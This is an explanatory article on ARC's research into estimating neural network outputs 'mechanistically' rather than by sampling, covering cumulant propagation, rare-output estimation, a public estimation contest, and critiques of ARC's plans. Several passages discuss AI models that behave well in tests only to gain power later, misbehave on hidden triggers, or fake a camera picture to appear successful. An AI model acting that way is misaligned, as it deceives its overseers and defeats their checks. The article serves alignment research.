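The first version of the principle has a loophole. The explanation π could contain the network's average output, and the estimator could copy it. The explanation would be short and the estimate would be fast and perfectly accurate, but π wouldn't explain anything.

ARC closes the loophole by giving the network a second input, c, called the context. The explanation is fixed before the context is drawn at random, and the estimator has to find the average over x for that particular context. The error bound becomes

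E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

The estimator's squared error, averaged over contexts, must be no larger than random sampling's. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10^30 contexts, far too many for π to list an answer for each. ARC does not require accuracy in every context, because c could encode a difficult program that π, written beforehand, could not explain.

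Under this version, a good explanation still only has to exist. A second version, which ARC calls "train and explain", is closer to what a developer needs. For every training algorithm, there must be an explaining algorithm that is given the same random choices, takes at most a constant multiple of the training time, and produces a suitable π. If explaining took as long as training, the total time would double.

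The estimator does not have to check that π is true in either version. A training algorithm might try many sets of weights and keep one whose average output is unusually high by luck. An explaining algorithm that tracked the search could report the high average but might have no short proof of it. ARC considers the lack of proof acceptable in "train and explain" because the principle already requires the estimates to be accurate on average over training runs.

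### Half-spaces, logical formulas and permanents

ARC began with problems whose parameters are random, not trained. In the first, k random planes pass through the centre of an n-dimensional sphere, and the task is to estimate what fraction of the sphere lies on the chosen side of every plane. This fraction is also the probability that every output neuron is active in a random network with a single ReLU layer. Each plane cuts the sphere in half, so a first guess is 1/2^k, but the true fraction depends on the angles between the planes.

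ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes a method for this and several similar problems. Each involves a product of k random factors, which here equal 1 on the chosen side of a plane and 0 on the other. The method multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step, because an exact description would grow exponentially.

For half-spaces, the simplified description is a polynomial whose degree d is the largest whole number with n^d ≤ 1/ε². In 100 dimensions, with a budget of a million samples, d is 3. ARC knows the distribution of the factors still to come, so it can calculate which features of the current product will affect the final answer most, on average. It keeps those and discards the others.

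The same approach works for random logical formulas. A formula in this family has k clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to estimate what fraction of true/false assignments satisfy all of them. A clause with three different variables is true for 7/8 of assignments, so a first guess is that (7/8)^k of assignments satisfy the formula. The actual fraction differs from this when clauses share variables, and the method estimates the difference.

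ARC reports that its methods for half-spaces and formulas roughly match or outperform sampling, apart from logarithmic factors, but that it is further behind on permanents of matrices of 0s and 1s. If such a matrix records which of n workers can do which of n jobs, its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job that they can do.

In 2025 ARC listed permanents of random matrices of 1s and −1s among the problems it had solved, but it has since called that case trivial. The permanent of such an n × n matrix is a sum of n! products, each equal to 1 or −1 and uncorrelated with the others. For n = 10, an estimator that always reports an average of zero is as accurate as one that samples about 3.6 million products. Since an estimator can sometimes match sampling without any new idea, the number of problems solved is weak evidence of progress unless their difficulty is known.

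### Cumulant propagation, layer by layer

ARC's most developed result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights over inputs drawn from a bell curve. Their algorithms use the weights of one particular network to estimate its average output, whereas much of the theory of random networks describes what happens on average over the weights.

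The method is called cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and the covariances between pairs of variables. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The simplest version of the algorithm, for ReLU networks, goes as follows:

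1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated.
2. Calculate the mean and variance of each neuron's weighted sum. In the first layer, the squares of a neuron's weights add up to about 2, so its sum has mean 0 and variance about 2.
3. Treat the sum as a bell curve and calculate what ReLU does to it. Replacing the negative half with zeros gives a mean of about 0.56 and a variance of about 0.68.
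4. Use these values as the inputs to the next layer and repeat, then report the means of the final outputs.

Treating the sums as bell curves is reasonable in a wide random network because each sum combines many small contributions. It is not exact after the first layer, and the simplest version also ignores correlations. Two neurons in the same layer receive the same inputs, so their sums usually have some covariance. In the first layer, this covariance is typically about 0.125 at a width of 256 neurons.

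The next version tracks these covariances. For neurons whose sums have mean zero, ReLU reduces a small covariance to about a quarter of its value, so a covariance of 0.125 becomes about 0.031. The exact formula has more terms, but the algorithm drops them because the largest is about 0.0006 here, and they shrink as the network gets wider.

The same shortcut would fail for a neuron's own variance. It would turn a variance of 2 into 0.50 instead of the correct 0.68, and a wider network would not reduce this error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such quantities separately. At higher orders, the same problem affects any cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once. When the highest order they track is odd, they also keep one number summarising the most important cumulants of the next order.

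When Wu and colleagues tested the method without these two adjustments, its error stopped falling as networks became wider, and it could no longer compete with sampling. ARC had introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, and other researchers had already developed methods for propagating means and covariances. According to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC found the details that make the method accurate only because it had set out to beat sampling. This is good evidence that the standard improved the research, since a version that loses to sampling might otherwise have looked satisfactory.

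### The theorems and the measurements

Let n be the network's width and K the highest order of cumulant the algorithm tracks. Wu and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error falls at least as fast as a constant times 1/n^K. Doubling the width of a sufficiently wide network should therefore reduce the error about eightfold when K is 3.

Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to achieve a mean squared error of ε². The first theorem shows that the basic algorithm takes at most a constant multiple of this time. The second theorem covers an algorithm that stores the largest tables of cumulants in compressed form. If ε² is no larger than about 1/n², this algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster than sampling by a factor of n.

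Both theorems require that the number of layers stay fixed as the width grows and that the tolerance not shrink faster than every power of 1/n. The error bound is an average over random weights, so it doesn't limit the error on any individual network. The proofs also require polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs to ReLU with more work, but for now the evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments.

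For those experiments they estimated the true averages from 2^34 samples, about 17 billion, for each of five random seeds. They measured computing cost in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. At a width of 256, the compressed algorithms compared with sampling as follows:

| Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | Better by a factor of about 1,000 |
| 4 | Better by a factor of about 10 to 100 |
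| 8 | Worse once the algorithm tracks fourth-order cumulants |

On networks with four hidden layers, the best algorithms beat random sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Sampling that spreads its inputs out evenly improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Results for the activation functions GELU and tanh were similar to those for ReLU.

The operation counts are for a more efficient program than the one Wu and colleagues ran. Tables of cumulants contain many repeated entries, and the counts leave out the redundant work the actual program does on them. Timed on a modern graphics processor, the algorithms still beat sampling for two hidden layers, but ARC acknowledges that in general they often lose to it. Better programming may well fix this.

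In a separate test, closer to the problem of rare catastrophes, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with one that outputs 1 if a neuron's sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was a small probability. Their algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than always answering zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,695. The algorithm had a relative error of under 30 percent for probabilities 100 times smaller, or about 1 in 570,000. It remained the best method tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695. Beyond that, no method did much better than answering zero.

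This is the numerical result most relevant to safety, because a mechanistic method gives useful estimates of events that a sample would probably miss. But the event is a random neuron exceeding a threshold in a random network, which is nothing like a model misbehaving when it has learned to.

The estimates can also guide training, because researchers can calculate how they change with the weights. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16 without running either network on sampled inputs. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve on its algorithms for random networks.

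### Why depth is a problem

Sampling is no less accurate in a deep network than in a shallow one, though each run takes longer. In cumulant propagation, however, each layer's errors feed into the next. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's mean squared error, relative to the output variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. Their measurements at width 256 roughly fit this pattern.

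If the conjecture describes the error well, going from four to eight layers multiplies the error by 2^4 = 16 when K is 4. The compute needed for the compressed algorithm also grows roughly with the square of the depth, while the compute needed for each sample grows in proportion to depth. Together these effects reduce the advantage over sampling by a factor of about 30, which eliminates most or all of the 10- to 100-fold lead at four layers.

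Greater width can restore the mechanistic method's lead over sampling at any fixed depth. But in narrow, deep networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimates worse. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the required accuracy keeps increasing. Wu and colleagues believe an algorithm whose error does not grow with depth is possible, but they have not found one.

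### How much depends on the word "mechanistic"

The matching sampling principle would be trivial without its third condition, because sampling itself meets the other two on average. That third condition relies on a word that ARC has not defined. According to a summary of Jacob Hilton's 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks through their inner workings. It cannot do so until someone defines that word.

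ARC answers that its opinions about what is mechanistic are strong enough for the principle to guide its research. That is a reasonable way to choose problems, but it means ARC partly judges its own success. Its informal tests also differ. *Competing with sampling* suggests, as an imperfect rule, that a mechanistic algorithm avoids random sampling, while Winer allows an estimator to choose at random which cases to examine, so long as it doesn't generalise from them. For GELU and tanh, Wu and colleagues calculate some averages by evaluating a function at 100 fixed points. They acknowledge that this step is arguably not mechanistic and leave the question for later.

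These doubts hardly affect the results for ReLU networks, because the algorithm never runs an input through the network and anyone can compare its errors and operation counts with those of sampling. The definition of "mechanistic" will matter more once explanations are involved. Somebody could, for example, train a second network on sampled averages to predict the answer for each context, and offer its weights as π. Testing on random contexts would not necessarily expose this, and only the requirement to be mechanistic would exclude it. Such an explanation might also fail on the rare behaviour that matters, because the second network would have been trained only on samples.

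### From random weights to trained ones

Most of ARC's results so far concern networks with random weights, for which the estimator needs no explanation because the weights have no special structure. These results show that deduction can compete with sampling on random networks, but they do not test the claim that trained networks have short, useful explanations. Trained weights are also far from typical random weights, so an error bound that averages over random weights does not apply to them, whereas sampling's error bound holds for every network.

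ARC compares its position to a proof by induction, in which the random network is part of the base case. The inductive step would update the estimator's advice each time training changes the weights. In a trained network, a few high-order cumulants may matter far more than the low-order ones, and the advice would have to identify them. Alternatively, the advice might describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. ARC doubts that this alternative works as stated, because a network could begin by scrambling its weights with a function that is hard to invert. The structure that matters would then be in the scrambled result.

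ARC has made some progress on a partly trained network with a single, very wide hidden layer. The first layer of weights is random, and only the second layer, v, is trained. The estimator must match sampling for every possible v, on average over the random first layer. Ordinary cumulant propagation is not enough, because some choices of v make the high-order cumulants the largest.

ARC approximates the network, up to its last activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs and uses the polynomial's coefficients as the explanation. The coefficients fit within the allowed length if the budget 1/ε² is smaller than the width of the hidden layer, and ARC believes that an explaining algorithm could learn them during training. This is a rare case in which ARC knows what π should contain.

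The estimator then has to add up an infinite series to turn the coefficients into an average output. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is time to approximate the sum by brute force. For layers that are large but not enormous, ARC reported substantial partial progress in 2025 and was looking for ways to recognise terms small enough to ignore, but it has not announced a complete solution since. Even a theoretical solution might run more slowly than sampling in practice, and it would cover only networks with one hidden layer and untrained first-layer weights.

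The results above all use inputs from a distribution with an exact mathematical description, but nobody has one for real data such as the questions people ask a chatbot. Winer is willing to learn about the data from samples, because training may have optimised the model, but not the world, to fool people. In a simple case, researchers could use samples to estimate the mean of a bell curve, then use a mechanistic method to calculate the network's average output over that curve. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on such problems.

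Winer described continued failure to find a structured toy problem that ARC fully understands as a "huge red flag". Success on more kinds of random network would not address that concern unless those networks also contained structure.

ARC thinks random recurrent networks might contain interesting structure. These networks apply the same weights repeatedly and can in principle carry out any computation, so such structure is much more likely to arise by chance than in an MLP. ARC suggests solving this case could be major progress towards the full principle. The estimator would receive no explanation and would probably have to search for the structure itself.

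## Tests on small networks and an open contest

ARC has also worked with small trained networks, in 2024 and again in early 2026. Later in 2026 it opened the random-network problem to outsiders through a contest with a public leaderboard.

### Rare outputs in small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC compared ways of estimating how often a language model produces an output too rare for random sampling to find. The models were transformers with one, two or four layers, and the inputs came from exactly specified distributions. The rare output was one particular token (a word or piece of a word) that the model ranked as the most likely to come next.

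The tests used tokens with probabilities between about one in a billion and one in 100,000. Running the models about 4.3 billion times established the true values. Each method could then use up to 65,536 runs. In a random sample of that size, even the most common of these tokens would appear less than once on average.

Importance sampling changes the input distribution to make the rare output more frequent, then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times more likely under the new distribution, a rare output on that input counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. Activation extrapolation works even if the rare output never appears in the samples. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the scores the model gives each token, and calculates how often the target token would have the highest score.

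Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by activation extrapolation and then plain sampling. This result was of limited use for worst-case purposes, because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the output, and it would fail on a model that misbehaves only on a trigger nobody can find. Wu and Hilton argued that stronger guarantees would need new methods, and ARC moved on to simpler networks, where it could test whether deduction beats sampling at all.

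### AlgZoo

AlgZoo, which ARC released in early 2026, is a collection of tiny networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. One task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC believed it more or less fully understood a 32-parameter network that does this for lists of three numbers. Despite substantial effort, it had not fully understood a 432-parameter network that handles lists of ten.

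These networks read the list one number at a time and update a set of h hidden neurons. For lists of n numbers, they need h weights to read the input, h² to update the neurons and nh to produce the answer. A network with four neurons and lists of three numbers has 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 parameters, and one with sixteen neurons and lists of ten numbers has 16 + 256 + 160 = 432.

ARC judges an explanation of a network by whether it can be used to estimate the network's accuracy mechanistically as well as sampling does. To keep the explanation from simply containing the answer, ARC suggests adding random noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. This standard is demanding because a researcher could correctly describe what several neurons do and still be unable to work out how often the network gets the answer wrong.

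AlgZoo provides more direct evidence about trained networks than ARC's results on random networks do, but the largest AlgZoo network with a successful result has 32 parameters.

### The contest's task and score

The White-Box Estimation Challenge, which ARC runs with the machine learning contest platform AIcrowd, again uses networks with random weights. Entrants submit a program that reads a ReLU network's weights and estimates every neuron's average output over inputs drawn from a normal distribution. AIcrowd ranks the programs only on their estimates for the last layer.

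Entrants may use any method, including plain sampling. But when ARC announced the contest, it wrote that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic and to avoid sampling entirely, as its own algorithms do in very wide networks. It was also "very confident" that somebody could significantly improve its methods.

The networks have changed twice since the warm-up round opened in May 2026:

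| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Hidden layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Budget per network, in arithmetic operations | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |

One run of a network with width n and L layers takes about 2n²L operations, so the budget allows about 65,000 runs in every phase. The organisers' reference answers come from about a billion runs.

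The score in Phase 1 was

mean squared error × max(0.1, C/B),

where C is the computation an entry used and B is the budget. Lower is better. An ordinary sampler gains nothing from using more of its budget, because doubling the number of runs halves the expected error and doubles the cost. It can only improve by getting less error from each run or by making each run cheaper. A mechanistic method has a different problem. Its error comes from approximations, so at some point extra computation stops helping, and the method then does best by being cheap.

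AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) lists $50,000 in prizes for Phase 1 and $100,000 for Phase 2. Most of the money goes to the best scores. ARC awards $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 at its discretion. Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), these prizes go to the method that most improves ARC's understanding. The guidelines favour mechanistic ideas over heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and indecipherable code.

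### Sampling led Phase 1

Prize rankings depend on a private re-run with fresh networks, so the public leaderboard is provisional. At the start of Phase 1, AIcrowd said it would announce the warm-up's private leaderboard soon. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that the Phase 1 re-run was still in progress. An entrant commented under that post that winners would be announced on 15 November.

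The same post says the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling". This summary doesn't rank the methods, but it comes from people who have the code for every entry. It also agrees with participants' write-ups, which the entrant jamesrahenry collected in *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026). The census covers seven families of technique and notes that most of the high-scoring entries had no write-up.

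The strongest documented entries run the network on carefully chosen inputs. skibidi toilet (2026), in *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, describes one of them in detail:

1. The contest's networks have no bias terms, so doubling an input doubles the output. The average over bell-curve inputs therefore equals the average over all directions multiplied by a known constant, about 15.98.
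2. The program runs the network on 66,048 directions. They form 129 sets of 256 mutually perpendicular directions, together with their opposites. For any polynomial of degree five or less, the average over these points is exactly the average over all directions.
3. It replaces the sampled means in the first layer with exact values, and rescales the sampled variances in the second layer to match exact ones.
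4. It uses 1,344 of the points to find neurons that rarely become active, and saves computation by treating those neurons separately.

The choice of points affects the error. Team Puffi, another entrant, compared several kinds of point set, and *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that random inputs gave about 2.9 times the error of the 129 sets. Several teams had independently arrived at nearly the same construction.

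Whether this counts as sampling depends partly on the definition. The first and third steps are deductions from the network's structure. But the final estimate assumes that 66,048 inputs represent all the others, and ARC's informal rule for mechanistic methods forbids that assumption.

Some entries combine the two approaches more fully. Team Puffi's best-scoring entry also calculates the averages at the ninth layer analytically, compares them with the sampled ones, and uses the difference to correct the final estimate. In the team's tests, the correction reduced the mean squared error by 17.6 percent and improved the estimates for 34 of 50 networks. Most of the accuracy still came from running the network.

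Team Puffi also entered a mechanistic method, which it presents in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*. Another mechanistic entry, in *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32*, tunes a chain of layer-by-layer estimates to limit the drift that builds up with depth. Their public scores compare with those of the documented samplers as follows:

| Entry | Method | Public score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
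| skibidi toilet | Chosen inputs with exact corrections | 0.86 |
| Team Puffi, first entry | Chosen inputs with an analytic correction | 0.91 |
| *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* | Mechanistic, with fitted constants | 9.97 |
| Team Puffi, second entry | Mechanistic, with fitted constants | 16.5 |

The gap between Team Puffi's two entries is the most informative, since the same people built both. Their sampler scored about 18 times better than their other entry. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes a similar result from a team that began with an analytic estimator, failed to improve on the organisers' example, and switched to a sampler that scored 23 times better.

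ARC's prediction was about the best possible algorithms, so contest entries cannot refute it. ARC also made this prediction when the contest used 8 hidden layers, although it had warned that the setup would change. Still, Phase 1 offered $50,000 and ran for six weeks, and no mechanistic method in the write-ups came within a factor of ten of the best documented sampler. This is evidence against the prediction for networks this narrow and deep.

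### Why depth favoured sampling

ARC already knew that cumulant propagation gets worse with depth, and the contest showed how much worse. According to skibidi toilet, a version that fits the budget has a mean squared error of 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ at the Phase 1 size. A better version reaches 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ but uses about three times the budget. The sampler's error was 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, about 28 times lower than the better version's, and it used 41 percent of the budget.

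The entrant hyojun_kwon measured how the error of ARC's third-order method grows with depth. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, the error rose by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8 as the depth doubled from 4 layers to 8, 16 and 32. Wu and colleagues conjectured an upper bound proportional to (L/n)³ for this version. If the bound were tight, the error would grow by a factor of 8 per doubling. The last measured factor is higher, which doesn't contradict the bound, since the error might have started well below it. But the measurements don't show growth slowing in deeper networks.

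Part of the cause is that the contest's networks pass small errors in the estimates of neurons' means from layer to layer almost unchanged, and every layer adds new ones. Correcting these errors is also difficult. In one entrant's measurements, errors from different layers partly cancelled, so a correction that upset this balance could make the final estimate worse.

Fourth-order cumulants take a lot of computation to track, so Team Puffi's mechanistic entry reconstructs them at each layer from at most four patterns in how the network responds to changes. On 30 test networks with 32 layers, its error was 77 percent lower than that of the third-order method and 48 percent lower than that of a fourth-order method that needs much more computation. The error also grew more slowly with depth. It was still almost eight times the error of sampling at the chosen points, so a contest judged by score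 alone would have given ARC little reason to look at the entry.

### A wider and shallower Phase 2

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, which cut the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64. AIcrowd says the purpose was to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive, though it expected 16 layers to remain a challenge. If the conjectured (L/n)³ describes the error well, the lower ratio alone reduces the third-order method's error by a factor of 8³ = 512, while sampling gets no comparable improvement.

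The ranking appears to have reversed, with propagation methods now ahead of sampling. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo, an entrant who stood around tenth in September, published a cumulant propagation method with a public score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. By 504aldo's measurements, pure sampling scores about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ on these networks, more than 200 times worse. The simple covariance method that the organisers supply as an example also beats sampling, with a score of 3.9 × 10⁻⁷. An early entry, *Complementary errors beat either branch*, found that a mixture of three parts covariance propagation and one part sampling scored about 25 percent better than its starting point, because the two methods made nearly unrelated errors. Entries near the top have since scored far better than such mixtures.

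Nobody outside the leading teams knows what their programs do. On 10 September the first-place entry had a lower error than 504aldo's and used about 16 percent of the budget, compared with 25 percent for 504aldo's. 504aldo guesses that the leaders keep more information about fourth-order cumulants and represent it more efficiently, but says that this explanation came from an AI system and that nobody has checked it. Submissions close on 17 October 2026, and write-ups for ARC's own prize are due a week later.

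If the leading entries turn out to be mechanistic, ARC's prediction will have held for one shape of network and done poorly for another. That would fit its theorems about wide networks. But the organisers chose the new shape after seeing which methods had won on the old one. A win for mechanistic methods in Phase 2 would be evidence that they work in wide networks, which ARC had already shown, and weaker evidence that anyone has solved the problem of depth.

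### What a public score adds

In ARC's earlier contest on eliciting latent knowledge, its researchers had to judge whether each proposal needed a new counterexample. In the open contest, a program computes the score, so an outsider who thinks ARC is wrong about sampling can show it without persuading anyone at ARC, which is roughly what happened in Phase 1.

Outsiders have also improved ARC's own algorithm. 504aldo calculates that the published third-order method would need 3.7 times the Phase 2 budget. The entry first rearranges the calculation to get the same result with about four large matrix multiplications instead of the seven in ARC's code. It then replaces most of the fourth-order information with the covariances multiplied by a single number for each layer, which halves the error with almost no extra computation. The later versions compress what the program stores about early layers.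 This compression and faster multiplication reduce the total computation to a quarter of the budget.

Entrants checked each other's claims in the replies. One tested the rule about a single number per layer and found that it explained 99.8 percent of the variation in the first layer but less than 5 percent in the fifteenth. 504aldo answered that they had measured different quantities, admitted that the write-up had mislabelled which covariances it used, and corrected the documentation. People with a reason to find mistakes rarely check ARC's internal experiments in this way.

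ARC also held the contest to find out how useful AI systems are for its research, because it thinks they are quickly getting better at problems with a clear numerical target. Some entrants have used them. An AI system wrote every line of 504aldo's estimator, while 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments. *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* also credits an AI system with proposing experiments and writing the code.

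ARC was unsure whether it could learn anything general from such entries, and 504aldo's shows why. The entry uses a number for each layer, fitted to eight public networks. This works, but 504aldo describes the reason as an open question. ARC would need to know the reason to tell whether the rule still works when the weights change, but entrants earn no credit on a leaderboard for finding it.

### What a public score distorts

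Before the contest started, ARC warned that the program counting arithmetic operations was "definitely hackable", for instance by changing the counts in memory. Much of what entrants did to improve their scores was legitimate but had little to do with estimating networks.

The counter counts calculations with 64-bit numbers double, so switching to 32-bit numbers halves the measured compute with no noticeable loss of accuracy. 504aldo improved an entry's score by 31 percent between two versions, with the same error, by using a known method for multiplying large matrices with fewer operations. The organisers confirmed that they allow this method. Another entrant copied the published code, changed one constant that controls the method, and reported a 3.5 percent better score and a rise of fourteen places. A third joked that 13 exact copies were already on the leaderboard under other people's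 names.

Running out of time also hurts an entry far more than inaccuracy does. If a program exceeds the time limit on a single network, the grader replaces its answer with zeros. According to skibidi toilet, the damage is about ten million times the entry's usual score for one network, enough to ruin any average. One team deliberately used fewer sample points than it could have, giving up some accuracy to keep a safety margin.

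The top scores on the Phase 1 leaderboard were the least trustworthy. Two entries had scores of 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, about 900 and 57 times better than skibidi toilet's. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that both disappeared after a final public rescore, with no technical account of how they had worked. Separately, marius_binner pointed to an entry in *Phase 1 final evaluation question* that used the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. A program might do this if it recognised the public networks and treated them differently. AIcrowd replied that it monitors the gap between public and private scores, and that only fresh networks will count for prizes.

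The organisers have tightened the rules as these problems appeared. In Phase 1, entrants could run code outside the counter, and that code was measured by its running time in seconds. Phase 2 requires every calculation to go through the counter. AIcrowd also plans to fix further counting errors that participants have reported and to rescore the affected entries before the final re-run. The same program may therefore have different scores in September and November.

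Testing on random networks distorts the results in a way that better counting can't fix. The samplers that won Phase 1 depend on networks having no bias terms and on inputs being spread evenly in all directions. The first step of skibidi toilet fails if a network has biases, and the guarantee for the special set of directions no longer holds when some directions matter more than others, as they do in real data. The fitted constants in the mechanistic entries also come from random networks, and nothing suggests they would suit trained ones.

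The contest can still improve the methods for random networks that ARC hopes to extend to trained ones. By September an entrant working alone could estimate the average outputs of random networks with 16.8 million weights far better than sampling could. ARC had tried and failed to explain a much smaller trained network from AlgZoo, with 432 weights.

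## Assessments by ARC's leaders, former staff and outside researchers

The contest ranks programs, but a score doesn't show whether better estimates for random networks bring anyone closer to an aligned AI. To judge that, outsiders have to rely on people who know the research. The most detailed published assessment is *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), a sequence of three posts. David Matolcsi worked at ARC as a theoretical researcher from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical of its plans.

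Soon after joining ARC, Matolcsi volunteered to explain its plans to the public. He kept putting it off because he could not describe them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood them most fully. He wrote the posts after leaving, with ARC's support, and warns that they probably contain serious misrepresentations. Where he reports that ARC has no solution to a problem, someone there may have one that he failed to understand, though he is fairly sure no one there has a simple and convincing one.

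A member of ARC's staff replied to him in 2025, and someone who was "back at ARC" wrote a longer reply in 2026. The second writer was almost certainly Christiano, who announced his return that year in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026). There he distinguishes learning about the world from testing "computational machinery" in nearly the same words as the 2026 reply.

### What an explanation can take for granted

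ARC hopes to explain any behaviour it observes in a neural network. Matolcsi's main objection is that some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. Given the word "Barack", GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continues with "Obama". The full reasons include an election and the events that led to it, but the network learned only that one word usually follows the other. Matolcsi calls this an empirical regularity, and he thinks an explanation has to accept such facts as given.

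A model's good behaviour in tests is a regularity too. An explanation that can simply assume the model behaves well when asked will never expose a model that does so only to gain power later. ARC therefore needs to accept some regularities without explanation and insist on reasons for others. Matolcsi noticed that his colleagues often postponed their hardest questions until they had solved this problem, on which they had made little progress. He came to think this was where the project was most likely to fail.

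ARC's plan at the time did not set a fixed line for what had to be explained. An algorithm would build up an explanation alongside the model's training, using a small percentage of the training compute. A loss function, a formula that scores the explanation, would steer the algorithm towards whatever was most important and easiest to explain. Matolcsi thought nobody knew how to write that formula. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned a theory that connects the two. An explanation that derives both facts from gravity seems better than one that lists them. If the formula rewards this, the algorithm may use all its compute working out Newton's physics before it explains any deception by the model. Matolcsi calls this the problem of capacity allocation.

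A commenter defended the plan by comparing it to ordinary training. Nobody specifies which facts a language model should memorise and which it should derive from a theory, yet gradient descent settles this as it reduces the prediction error. The commenter thought a good loss function for explanations might do the same. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because ordinary training only has to find a model that predicts well, and that model may be a schemer. An explanation has to reveal the scheming, even though it doesn't affect the model's performance, without wasting effort on all the other details that don't affect performance.

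In the 2025 reply, the ARC staff member suggested a more modest goal, a theory of heuristic arguments developed well enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. The staff member thought this would probably be useful for something, even if the plans for anomaly detection and rare events changed. Matolcsi asked for a useful application that did not require solving the problem of empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, the staff member conceded that no realistic one exists, because any model dangerous enough to matter will have learned from real data. They still wanted to work out what an explanation is first, but agreed that ARC should study both problems in parallel to some extent.

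By 2026 ARC had changed the plan. It had earlier expected explanations to take some logical facts as given, such as the value of a queen in chess. That left the plan open to Matolcsi's objection that an explanation could then also take it as given that the model tells the truth. ARC now wants to explain purely computational systems completely. For a chess program playing a known opponent, for example, it should be able to calculate how much losing a queen reduces the chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out a set of games. An explanation may assume facts only about data whose source nobody can describe exactly.

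ARC also believes it no longer has to allocate capacity among the things to be explained. As in the matching sampling principle, it wants a single explanation, about as long as the network itself, that describes all the structure the network learned in training. The explanation leaves out unstructured details, and the estimator works out more of them as its computing budget grows. Nobody has to decide in advance which questions the explanation should cover, although a very specific question may need extra advice.

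This answers much of the objection, but ARC acknowledges that it makes the target far more ambitious. An allocation problem also remains, because ARC still has to choose which facts about the data to assume. It prefers simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, whereas "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learner that favours simple facts would not adopt it. This preference handles good behaviour well, but gravity is harder. One law is simpler than a long list of facts about apples and moons, so the preference could still lead the algorithm to search for physics that the model doesn't know. ARC expects the assumed facts to cover at least everything the model could have learned, but this sets no upper limit on the work.

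Matolcsi, who made the most detailed objections, has not assessed the new plan. In reply to the update, he said he was no longer close enough to the research to engage constructively.

### Tools, people and other AIs

Many things an AI does depend on something outside it. If an AI solves problems by running Python code, an explanation of its success has to include the fact that Python works. If it searches the web or talks to people, the explanation has to include facts about the internet and human nature. While Matolcsi was at ARC, the answer there was that an explanation needs to include only the information the model has. He could not see how this fitted with ARC's aim of explaining why the AI actually succeeds, rather than why it believes it will.

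In 2026, ARC answered that it wants to explain the real success. The explanation will include learned facts about the environment, such as the fact that a calculator returns correct results, and ARC will judge those facts by how well they predict what happens. ARC has spent less time on this question than on the others. It expects that the plan, if it fails, will probably fail even in closed settings such as a Python interpreter.

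Explanations that refer to goals create a further problem, because a goal doesn't determine the methods used to reach it. Matolcsi expects to find food in a shop in the morning because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job, even though he doesn't know where the food comes from. An explanation of an AI's actions will need similar steps whenever other agents are involved. But "the AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is competent" is true both of an AI that guards the diamond and of one that fakes the picture. The same difficulty arises if the AI hires people or builds a second AI to do the work.

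ARC agrees about the second AI and does not promise to solve that problem. It hopes to give good alignment techniques to AIs that do research, as it would to human researchers, and accepts that the systems those AIs build may still be misaligned. This narrows what a solution would cover and leaves open how far an explanation may rely on goals when the agents are people.

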